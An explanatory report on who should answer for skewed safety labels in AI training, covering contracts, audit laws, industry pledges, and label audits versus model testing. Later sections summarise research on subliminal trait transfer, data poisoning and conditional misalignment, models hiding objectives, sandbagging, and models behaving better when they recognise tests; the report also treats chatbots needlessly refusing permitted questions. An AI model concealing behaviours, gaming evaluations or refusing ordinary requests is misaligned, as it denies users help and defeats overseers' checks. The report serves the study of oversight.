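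A contract can make a labelling firm answer for its labels in several ways. The firm can warrant, for example, that at least 90 percent of its labels match the developer's policy. It can give the developer the right to audit its records or visit its offices. The developer can reserve the right to reject a faulty batch and withhold payment until the firm relabels it.

These clauses protect the developer against skew only if they define a fault carefully. A batch in which every error favours refusal still satisfies the warranty if 90 percent of its labels are correct. To reject it, the developer would need a clause that limits the errors on any one subject, or the share of errors in one direction. The developer would also need enough time to use the clause, because it might notice the refusals only after training the model and paying the firm.

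A more general weakness of contracts, which Montinaro describes for data sharing as a whole, is that the parties mainly protect their own interests and can use limits on liability to shift the risk onto one side. The EU's Data Act overrides some of these terms between companies, but only where the party that imposed the term broke the contract deliberately or through gross negligence. A labelling firm whose annotators misread a vague instruction would rarely have done either, even if the Data Act covered its contract. The person who needed an answer about her medicine has no say in the contract, and the two companies are free to agree that neither will look for needless refusals.

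A buyer can also judge a labelling firm against international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it allocates responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, and outside bodies can certify companies against it. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, and one part gives guidance on labelling. A firm could use these standards to show that it has a process for reviewing labels and correcting mistakes. However, a certificate for a management system does not guarantee the quality of any particular batch, and a certified firm could still instruct its annotators to refuse whenever they were unsure.

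Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, has written guidance for developers that buy labels. Its *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* lists questions to discuss with a vendor when choosing one, negotiating the contract, and monitoring and closing the project. A separate template covers what a developer should monitor and publish about its own practices. The organisation describes both as steps toward "shared responsibility" and released them in draft for public comment.

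The questions concern how vendors treat their workers more than whether the labels are accurate. Partnership on AI argues that the two are connected, because low pay, unclear expectations and poor support affect data quality. That is plausible, and a developer that asked about quotas would learn before signing whether annotators had time to read carefully. But a well-paid annotator with plenty of time will still follow a guideline that favours refusal, so good working conditions are likely to reduce careless mistakes more than skew caused by the guidelines.

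### When everyone is responsible

Critics of a divided duty expect each company to leave the checking to the other. Cobbe and colleagues connect this to the "problem of many hands", where it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. Supply chains make the problem worse because a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. A developer may know its labelling firm and the firm's subcontractor, but not whom the subcontractor hired.

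Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI companies often send labelling abroad, to contractors such as Sama, and that weaker labour and data protection laws there can reduce the companies' legal risk. Authorities in those countries would have to enforce any legal duty on the labelling firm, and they may care little about what an American chatbot refuses to answer. The developer could point to the firm's duty while knowing that nobody was likely to enforce it.

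Widder and Nafus (2022) found this attitude when they interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. One had built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He knew the translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know that too, and he placed final responsibility on the client that deployed the service. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from using the pipe for gun barrels.

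The interviews are only indirect evidence about labels, because the interviewees were not managers at labelling firms and the researchers recruited some of them through existing contacts. But a labelling firm and a developer could easily have the same conversation about a skewed batch. The firm could say that it followed the developer's instructions, the developer could say that it hired specialists and relied on their quality control, and both could be telling the truth.

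The Chinese draft, for example, requires "data requesters and data annotators", meaning the buyer and the labelling organisation, to organise safety training for the people who label, but does not specify which of them should teach what. If these workers never learn how to handle questions about medicines, each organisation can say that it expected the other to cover the subject.

One alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for this approach. If the developer were strictly liable, it would have to pay even for a skew that the labelling firm had caused and concealed. It could try to recover the money under the contract, and it would have a strong reason to negotiate audit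 rights in advance. But strict liability would not determine who should check the labels.

### Named tasks and records

Defenders of a divided duty reply that it fails when the division is vague. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's study were reacting to guidelines that asked them in general terms to consider how their systems might cause harm. A contract or standard can instead assign each task to one party and require a record that the party did it.

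Suppose the developer must approve every change to the labelling guidelines, and the firm must log each version and the date it came into use. The developer relabels a sample and finds that all the mistakes favour refusal. It checks the log and finds that they began when the firm added the sentence "if in doubt, prefer the refusal". The firm pays for the new labels if it never sent the change for approval, and the developer pays if it approved the change. Neither company can blame the other, because each duty was assigned to only one of them.

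This works for failures that the list's drafters foresaw. It helps less when each dataset is within the agreed error limit but the way the developer combines them creates a skew, because no one has failed at a named task. The contract or standard therefore needs to say who is responsible by default, and the obvious choice is the developer, which decided on the mix. Similarly, Reed and colleagues keep the regulated company primarily responsible while giving duties to its suppliers.

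Records can also replace the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how keeping records for accountability can change the oversight it is meant to support. Under a rule that every safety label needs a logged approval, a reviewer could click "approve" 2,000 times a day without checking the labels and still leave a complete record. The log is more useful if it includes the time spent on each item and someone compares a sample of the approved labels with the policy. The Chinese assessment of GB/T 45654 checks that the approvals exist, which is easier than checking that reviewers examined the labels properly.

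There is little evidence on how well divided duties work in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains, and labelling contracts are usually private. The main argument for giving the firm some of the duty is that it can see the causes of skew early. This helps a developer only if the firm reports what it finds, and the firm writes its own correction logs and approval records.

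## The case for outside auditors and public authorities

A labelling firm and the developer that hires it both gain from calling the labels good. The firm is paid when the developer accepts a batch, and the developer can release its model sooner if the batch needs no repairs. They can agree to accept a batch even if the annotators preferred refusals on most questions about medicines. Later, the chatbot declines to tell a user whether she can take two painkillers together, although she had no part in that agreement and will probably never hear of it.

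Supporters of outside audits want someone independent to check the labels on behalf of the people who rely on them. Investors have a similar problem, since they rely on accounts in which managers have reason to overstate the company's performance. The usual remedy is an auditor from another firm.

The argument is stronger for some faults than for others. A developer loses customers if its model refuses things they plainly need, so it already has a reason to look for skews that paying customers notice. It has less reason to look for skews that mainly affect people who use the free version or write in a language that brings in little revenue. A skew toward answering can even please customers, because a dangerous answer, such as a recipe for poison, usually harms someone other than the customer who asked for it.

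The outsider could be a private auditor or a public authority with legal powers. Rules for both now exist, at least on paper, but their drafters were mostly thinking of disasters and finished models. Whether an auditor would ever examine the labelled data therefore depends on the details of the rules.

### Illinois and its compulsory audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had similar laws on transparency and reporting, but they did not require audits. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

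The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of any developer that has revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so safety training counts toward the threshold. The audit provisions do not mention labels or training data.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that requires it to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, a cyberattack or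 serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The Act excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

A needless refusal to explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is therefore well outside the audit, and so is a skew on medicines. The audit might cover a skew in the other direction, such as annotators often preferring detailed answers to questions about growing dangerous pathogens. A developer would normally list refusal training among its safeguards against biological weapons, and the auditor has to check that the developer does what it promised in its framework. If it promised that staff would relabel a sample of these pairs, the auditor should ask for evidence that they did. If it promised only to test the finished model, the auditor can verify the tests without checking the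 labels. Because the developer writes the framework, it has a large say in whether the audit extends to the labels.

The Act gives some support to an auditor who wants the labels, because it grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for making sure that contractors carry them out. A labelling firm is a contractor, so an auditor could reasonably ask who supervises it. But the Act gives the firm no duties of its own. If only the firm holds the records of how long each annotator spent on each pair, the auditor will probably need the developer to have a contractual right to them.

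Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act does exempt any unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some anyway.

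### California's rules for auditors

California has passed two laws about auditors. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

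A developer might still pay for an audit because of a provision on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to audit whatever they expect to be sued over. They are more likely to fear a lawsuit over a dangerous answer than over a refusal, so they would probably focus the audit on dangerous answers.

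The criteria in SB 813 also concern an auditor's ability to assess a system or model "in operation". An organisation could meet them by testing the finished chatbot well, without ever examining a preference pair. The agency is free to add criteria about training data, and the law requires it to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If California ever recognises a method for auditing labels, the method could well come from these groups.

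The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must give the client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law.

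SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, many label audits will fall outside the definition, because California has no general law against skewed safety labels. The state does require developers to describe the types of labels in their training data, so an audit of how a developer prepares that description might be covered. The auditor could then confirm that the developer correctly reported using preference pairs, without assessing whether the preferences leaned toward refusal.

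### The White House accord and the pledges

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

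The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The controls should monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because it includes training, the accord comes closer to covering the labels than a promise to test finished products would. But the controls monitor the model, and the auditor assesses only whether the controls operate as intended, so a company that measured its model's behaviour every week of training could pass without ever rereading a label.

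The accord also does not specify a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to develop standards together. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet those deadlines, the auditors will be in place a month before the deadline for minimum standards on the controls they are meant to assess.

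Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. If their terms of access allowed it, such evaluators could be well placed to check labels, because they could read a batch before the developer trains on it and ask the staff who wrote the labelling instructions what they meant. Evaluators who were only permitted to query the model would learn little more about the labels on site than they would remotely.

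Congress could turn some of this into law. A bill now before it, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### European verifiers and the Commission's powers

*Recital 67* of the EU AI Act allows companies to use third parties that offer certified compliance services, including verification of data governance and dataset integrity.

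The company that sorts emergency patients by urgency could hire such a service to check whether annotators had marked women's chest pain as less urgent. The recital permits this but does not require it. It leaves open who would certify the service and whether verifying "data governance" means checking the labels themselves or reviewing documents about them. Like Article 10, it covers only high-risk systems.

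For general-purpose models, the EU relies instead on the European Commission's new enforcement powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the developer does not choose who examines the model.

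The Commission could probably use these powers to obtain labels if it needed them to check a specific duty, but it is hard to find a duty that applies. A developer of a general-purpose model must document certain things about its data, so the Commission could compare the labels with the documents and penalise a false description. It would be harder to penalise an accurate description of skewed labels. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, and labels that taught a model to help with biological weapons would be relevant to that duty. As in Illinois, the authorities have a clearer legal basis for examining labels that make a model dangerous than for examining labels that make it refuse harmless questions.

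### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep labels private. Preference pairs and the instructions behind them cost money to produce and show how a company wants its model to behave, so a competitor could learn a great deal from them. Some pairs are also dangerous, since two responses to a question about nerve agents may include one that answers it.

The Illinois law deals with this by letting developers require auditors to read the material on the developer's premises and keep it confidential. Developers can also restrict auditors from taking notes, making copies or removing anything.

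Labels suit this arrangement fairly well because people can read them one at a time. At two minutes per pair, an auditor could read 300 pairs in ten hours. If a batch of 1,000 pairs contained 80 wrong refusals about medicines, a random sample of 300 would include about 24 of them, so she could notice the problem without taking the file away.

Secure access rules that stop an auditor from copying data make it harder for anyone else to check her work. A second auditor cannot review pairs that the first was not allowed to copy, and a ban on notes would make it difficult even to count the errors by subject. Developers can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit. Readers might learn that the auditor found a problem with labels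 in one category but not which category. They would have to trust the auditor, so her competence and independence matter more under secure access.

### No agreed standard for a correct label

Auditors of safety labels have no equivalent of the published accounting rules that accountants use to check a company's accounts. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can govern how they sample and document their work but cannot determine whether a chatbot should explain how to taper off an antidepressant.

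The simplest standard for auditing the labels is the developer's own policy. If the policy is to answer questions about tapering off medication and the annotators kept choosing refusals, the auditor can report a skew without judging the medicine. But if the policy is to refuse, the auditor would approve those refusals even if most doctors thought the policy absurd.

A public authority that set its own standard could also find fault with the policy. That would give officials considerable influence over what chatbots say. China's standards, which count criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety matter, are a warning of how a government might use that influence. An American or European authority might confine itself to medicines and weapons. But people there also disagree about what a model should say on abortion or immigration, and each new government could revise the standard.

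The developers could agree on a standard among themselves, as the accord encourages for safety in general. Crowell & Moring think the companies' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. A shared rule on which questions to refuse might attract similar complaints, since it would reduce the differences between competing products.

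It seems better to give the outside auditor a narrow task. The developer publishes its policy, and the auditor checks the labels against it and states plainly in the report that it did not judge the policy itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly asks for AI audits in general to have defined criteria and reports that make their scope and limits clear. Critics would then know what the policy was and whether the labels followed it, so they could challenge the policy directly. The user who got no answer about her painkillers could at least find out whether the company intended that.

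### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the American arrangements, the developer generally chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law forbids making the payment, or its size, depend on the result, and SB 813 has the same rule for the organisations that California recognises. But an Illinois developer must retain an auditor every year, and the law doesn't stop it from hiring a different one after an unwelcome report, so an auditor who wants to keep the client may be reluctant to criticise it.

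The scope of an audit may matter more than its fee. Suppose one firm offers to relabel 2,000 preference pairs by hand, and another offers to interview managers and read the labelling guidelines. The second offer is cheaper but less likely to find problems. Desai, writing about the White House accord, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but her description of the accord is accurate.

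She also raises the case of a firm that evaluates controls it helped to design. A similar problem could arise with labels if a consultancy wrote a developer's annotation guidelines and later audited the results, because it would tend to read an ambiguous instruction the way it had intended it.

The Illinois rule on independence is weak on labelled data because it doesn't mention the developer's suppliers. It bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other, so Meta could not hire Scale AI, which it partly owns, as its auditor. But as worded, the rule would seem to let a labelling firm's parent company audit a developer that trains on the firm's labels, provided neither the parent nor the developer had a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among its personnel, but disclosure would not stop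 the audit.

AB 1405 has a wider rule, which prohibits an audit if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A stake in the labelling firm should count. The final law is weaker on jobs than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version prohibits seeking or accepting one only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer a few days later.

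A register could still make auditors more careful. An auditor that loses its registration can no longer sell covered audits in California, so one that approves bad work for one client risks losing all the others. This applies to label audits only if the law covers them and somebody discovers the bad work. Annotators may be the most likely to discover it, because they know what their supervisors told them to do. AB 1405 lets any member of the public report an auditor, but annotators who don't know whose model they are training won't know which auditor to report.

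A more direct remedy would be for a public authority, instead of the developer, to choose the auditor and recover the cost through a levy on developers. The auditor would then depend on the authority for its next job. The Commission's power to appoint experts is similar, but it covers investigations of particular models, not yearly checks. The authority would need staff who understood preference data well enough to recognise a poor audit, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it oversaw.

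## The case for testing the trained model instead

Instead of auditing the labels, supporters of testing would put thousands of questions to the trained model and count its failures. They argue that a failure affects the user in the same way whatever caused it. If a chatbot refuses to say whether two painkillers can be taken together, the user goes without help, whether the cause was annotators who preferred refusals, initial training text full of warnings, or a developer who mixed good datasets in bad proportions.

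Testing the trained model can reveal faults from any source, whereas a label audit finds only those in the labels. The audit may also report faults that never affect users, such as two vendors' opposite biases that cancel out in training. On this view, the auditor's fee would be better spent on more test questions. Some official rules already tend to favor testing the model, including China's limit on needless refusals and California's criteria for auditors in SB 813.

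The most striking evidence for testing the trained model comes from experiments in which a model picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to that trait.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and describe its design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a second model, the student, only on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

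The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used about 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. It did so 87 percent of the time when they trained only a tiny add-on to the weights, using a version of a common, low-compute technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model without LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that it is an artefact of LoRA now looks too strong.

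Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model, meaning the same network with the same weights. One explanation, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that the link between cats and certain numbers is an accident of one network's internal structure, so a student can connect the numbers to cats only if it shares that structure.

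Later experiments mostly support this condition. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 to 59.8 percent after it trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at the task. A student from another model family did not improve. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students ended with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14 percent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

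All this matters for labels because AI systems now produce many of them, and a developer may well use one version of its model to label data for the next. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a biased judge can pass on a trait through its choices alone. A neutral student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge, a separate copy of the same model, then scored each list by how much an instruction to love cats raised its probability:

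score = log P(list, given the cat instruction) − log P(list, given a neutral instruction)

The highest-scoring list became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. After direct preference optimization on these pairs, the student's preference for cats rose relative to a control model, and it fell when the researchers swapped the labels. An auditor who read the pairs would have seen two lists of numbers in each and no reason to object to either choice.

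The study used one fairly small model, and the effect was weak for pandas. It also relied on the judge's internal probabilities. An AI labeller normally just states which response is better, and the researchers have only preliminary results for that case. But a related method, which Feng and colleagues also tested, works on real preference data. It scores an existing dataset in a similar way and keeps only the pairs that best fit the hidden preference. It doesn't change the original labels, so an auditor could agree with every one and still miss the bias, which comes from how the pairs were selected. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier work on this method found that preferences can pass between model families.

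### How a test can miss the same trait

Subliminal learning shows that reading labels can miss a problem, but testing the trained model can too if the test uses a different opening instruction from training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under an opening instruction that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers, compared with 1 percent when the instruction introduced it as Qwen, another model. With no instruction, it mentioned wolves in 13 percent of its answers, not far above the 9 percent for a model without the extra training.

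Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story. The researchers knew which animal to look for, but a safety tester would have no reason to ask about a particular animal.

The data also isn't always as clean as it looks. In one variant of the experiment, the teacher answers ordinary requests and a filter removes every visible reference to its preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges could often still identify the preference by reading what remained. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that its method can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance.

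For labels from an AI judge, one of the most useful facts is which model did the judging, because a shared base model makes transfer much more likely. The developer can find this in its records but not by testing the student. Testing the judge may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears, varying where in each document it appeared. Teachers that saw the preference at the start were about as biased as those that saw it at the end, but passed on much less of the bias. Tang and colleagues conclude that knowing what a teacher will pass on requires examining its training data as well as its behaviour.

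### How many bad examples it takes

A second line of research concerns data with visible faults. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved on subjects far from programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Someone reading the data would have predicted the insecure code but probably not the other behaviour, so the result favours testing the trained model.

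In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI varied the share of incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Broad misbehaviour appeared when 25 percent of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, but it took 75 percent for insecure code. The same error rate can therefore be harmless in one subject and serious in another, so a developer who learns from an audit only that a quarter of the labels are wrong cannot predict how the model will behave.

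It also matters which examples are bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the harmful examples could cut a model's misbehaviour by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Testing the trained model would detect this difference, which a count of errors would miss.

Wang and colleagues also found that further training on about 120 examples of secure code stopped nearly all the broad misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code. If so few examples are usually enough to repair a model, a developer can reasonably wait for the test results instead of reading labels in advance.

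There are two reasons to doubt that testing the trained model is enough. Wang and colleagues found that when 5 percent of the data was bad, a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters had already grown stronger in their models, although behavioural tests still showed no misbehaviour. They recommend that developers prioritise verifying data used near the end of training, which is normally when safety training takes place. People can also tamper with training data on purpose, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on such poisoning found effects from much smaller shares of bad data.

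The other reason is that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful. Similarly, a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent good conversations did well on the standard questions, but misbehaved in 22 percent of its answers when a prompt asked for them in the form of computer code. Some of this misbehaviour remained when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code, and it could persist after further training on 10,000 good conversations.

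Someone who had read a few dozen of the recipes would have noticed the poison in the fish dishes and known to ask the model about fishing trips. A tester who hadn't read them would have to think of fish on their own, along with every other subject where the data might be bad.

These experiments are artificial, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment is brittle, since it appeared and disappeared as the researchers alternated bad data with good. Most of the experiments also trained models to imitate bad answers rather than training them on preferences, although Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The fish recipes still resemble a skew that a labelling firm might produce, because the fault is confined to one subject in an otherwise sound dataset.

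Random sampling doesn't solve this problem for the tester. If a model wrongly refuses one in 200 harmless questions, and all the refused questions are about one group of medicines, a test of 300 random questions has a 22 percent chance of missing them all. If the test includes one or two, the refusals will look like ordinary mistakes.

### Auditors with and without the training data

Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it when questioned, then asked four teams to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

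The result is evidence against relying only on questioning the model, but it doesn't show how much the data helped, because the successful teams had the weights too. The result also comes from only one model and four teams.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a larger set of cases. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of its attempts when it could only chat, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity did worse. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools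 was 22 percent.

One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, on two versions of the model, when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic because its training data contained many such users. The tool recovered a trace of the training data, but an auditor with access could have read the data directly.

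Models that deliberately hide a behaviour are an extreme case. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified one correctly at first, and two with more powerful methods. By contrast, a model that has learned from skewed labels to refuse questions about medicines will refuse as soon as a tester asks one. Testing should therefore work much better for ordinary skew than these exercises suggest, provided the tester asks about the right subject.

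### Models that recognise tests

A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI says this ability has grown with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from having almost none of this ability to nearly the American level within months.

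The obvious worry is that models behave better in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative.

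By contrast, OpenAI's researchers found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real coding sessions, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but 23 percent of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the genuine warnings for an attack. The researchers describe the match between the test and the real sessions as approximate.

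A refusal test could go wrong in the same way. A model may treat a list of questions about medicines as a safety test that calls for caution, and refuse more of them than it would if real users asked. The developer would then look for a skew in labels that were fine.

The evidence is mixed on whether test results are unreliable when a model recognises the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests but does not intend to rely on them alone, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Auditing the labels has one advantage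 over testing the model, because labels stay the same whether or not anyone is checking them.

### Tests depend on labels too

Testing also relies on labels that someone has to check. When a model gives thousands of answers, a group of annotators or another AI model usually judges whether each one is acceptable, and their verdicts can be skewed like any other labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, defined misbehaviour more narrowly than Betley and colleagues had and therefore used a stricter AI grader, so the same answers could receive different scores in the two studies.

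The danger is greatest when the same people or the same model label both the training data and the test responses. Suppose an AI judge treats every question about doses as a request for dangerous instructions. If the developer uses it to label the training data, the model will learn to refuse such questions. If the same judge then scores the test, it will mark those refusals as correct, and the model will pass.

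### Who would run each check

Testing the model and auditing the labels can't replace each other. If a developer could do only one, it should probably test the model, because a test can detect faults whatever their cause and measures what users will experience. But a failed test shows only that the model refuses too many questions about medicines. To find the cause, someone has to examine the labels and the records behind them.

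The checks work best in sequence. Before training, an auditor reads a sample of the labels and lists anything odd, such as a run of refusals on one group of medicines. The testers then add questions on those subjects to their standard set. If the trained model fails on a subject not on the list, the auditor goes back to the labels for that subject.

Anyone with access to the chatbot can test it, including a university, a consumer group or a public authority, and can repeat the test after every update without the developer's permission. The developer should run its own tests before release, but it should not be the only tester, for the same reasons it should not be the only judge of its labels. Auditing the labels, however, requires the developer's cooperation, because outsiders can't otherwise obtain the preference pairs. Only the developer's staff, or an outside auditor given access by the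 developer or the law, can do it, and the labelling firm would supply its guidelines and logs.

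## What counts as skew, and why averaging does not remove it

The reference standard an auditor chooses can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers she can take in a day, and 100 annotators choose between a response that states a maximum dose and one that tells her to ask a doctor. Seventy choose the stated dose. If the developer's policy is to answer such questions, the other 30 labels are wrong, and the errors lean toward refusal. If the auditor instead relies on a pharmacist who thinks the stated dose is too high, or on public opinion that chatbots should leave doses to doctors, the 70 labels are wrong and the errors lean toward answering.

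The standard used also affects who can audit the labels, because a developer knows its own policy best but may know less about painkillers than a pharmacist does.

### Three accounts of what annotators do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. Coyne writes about how to design the labelling, but the annotators' role also affects who could audit it.

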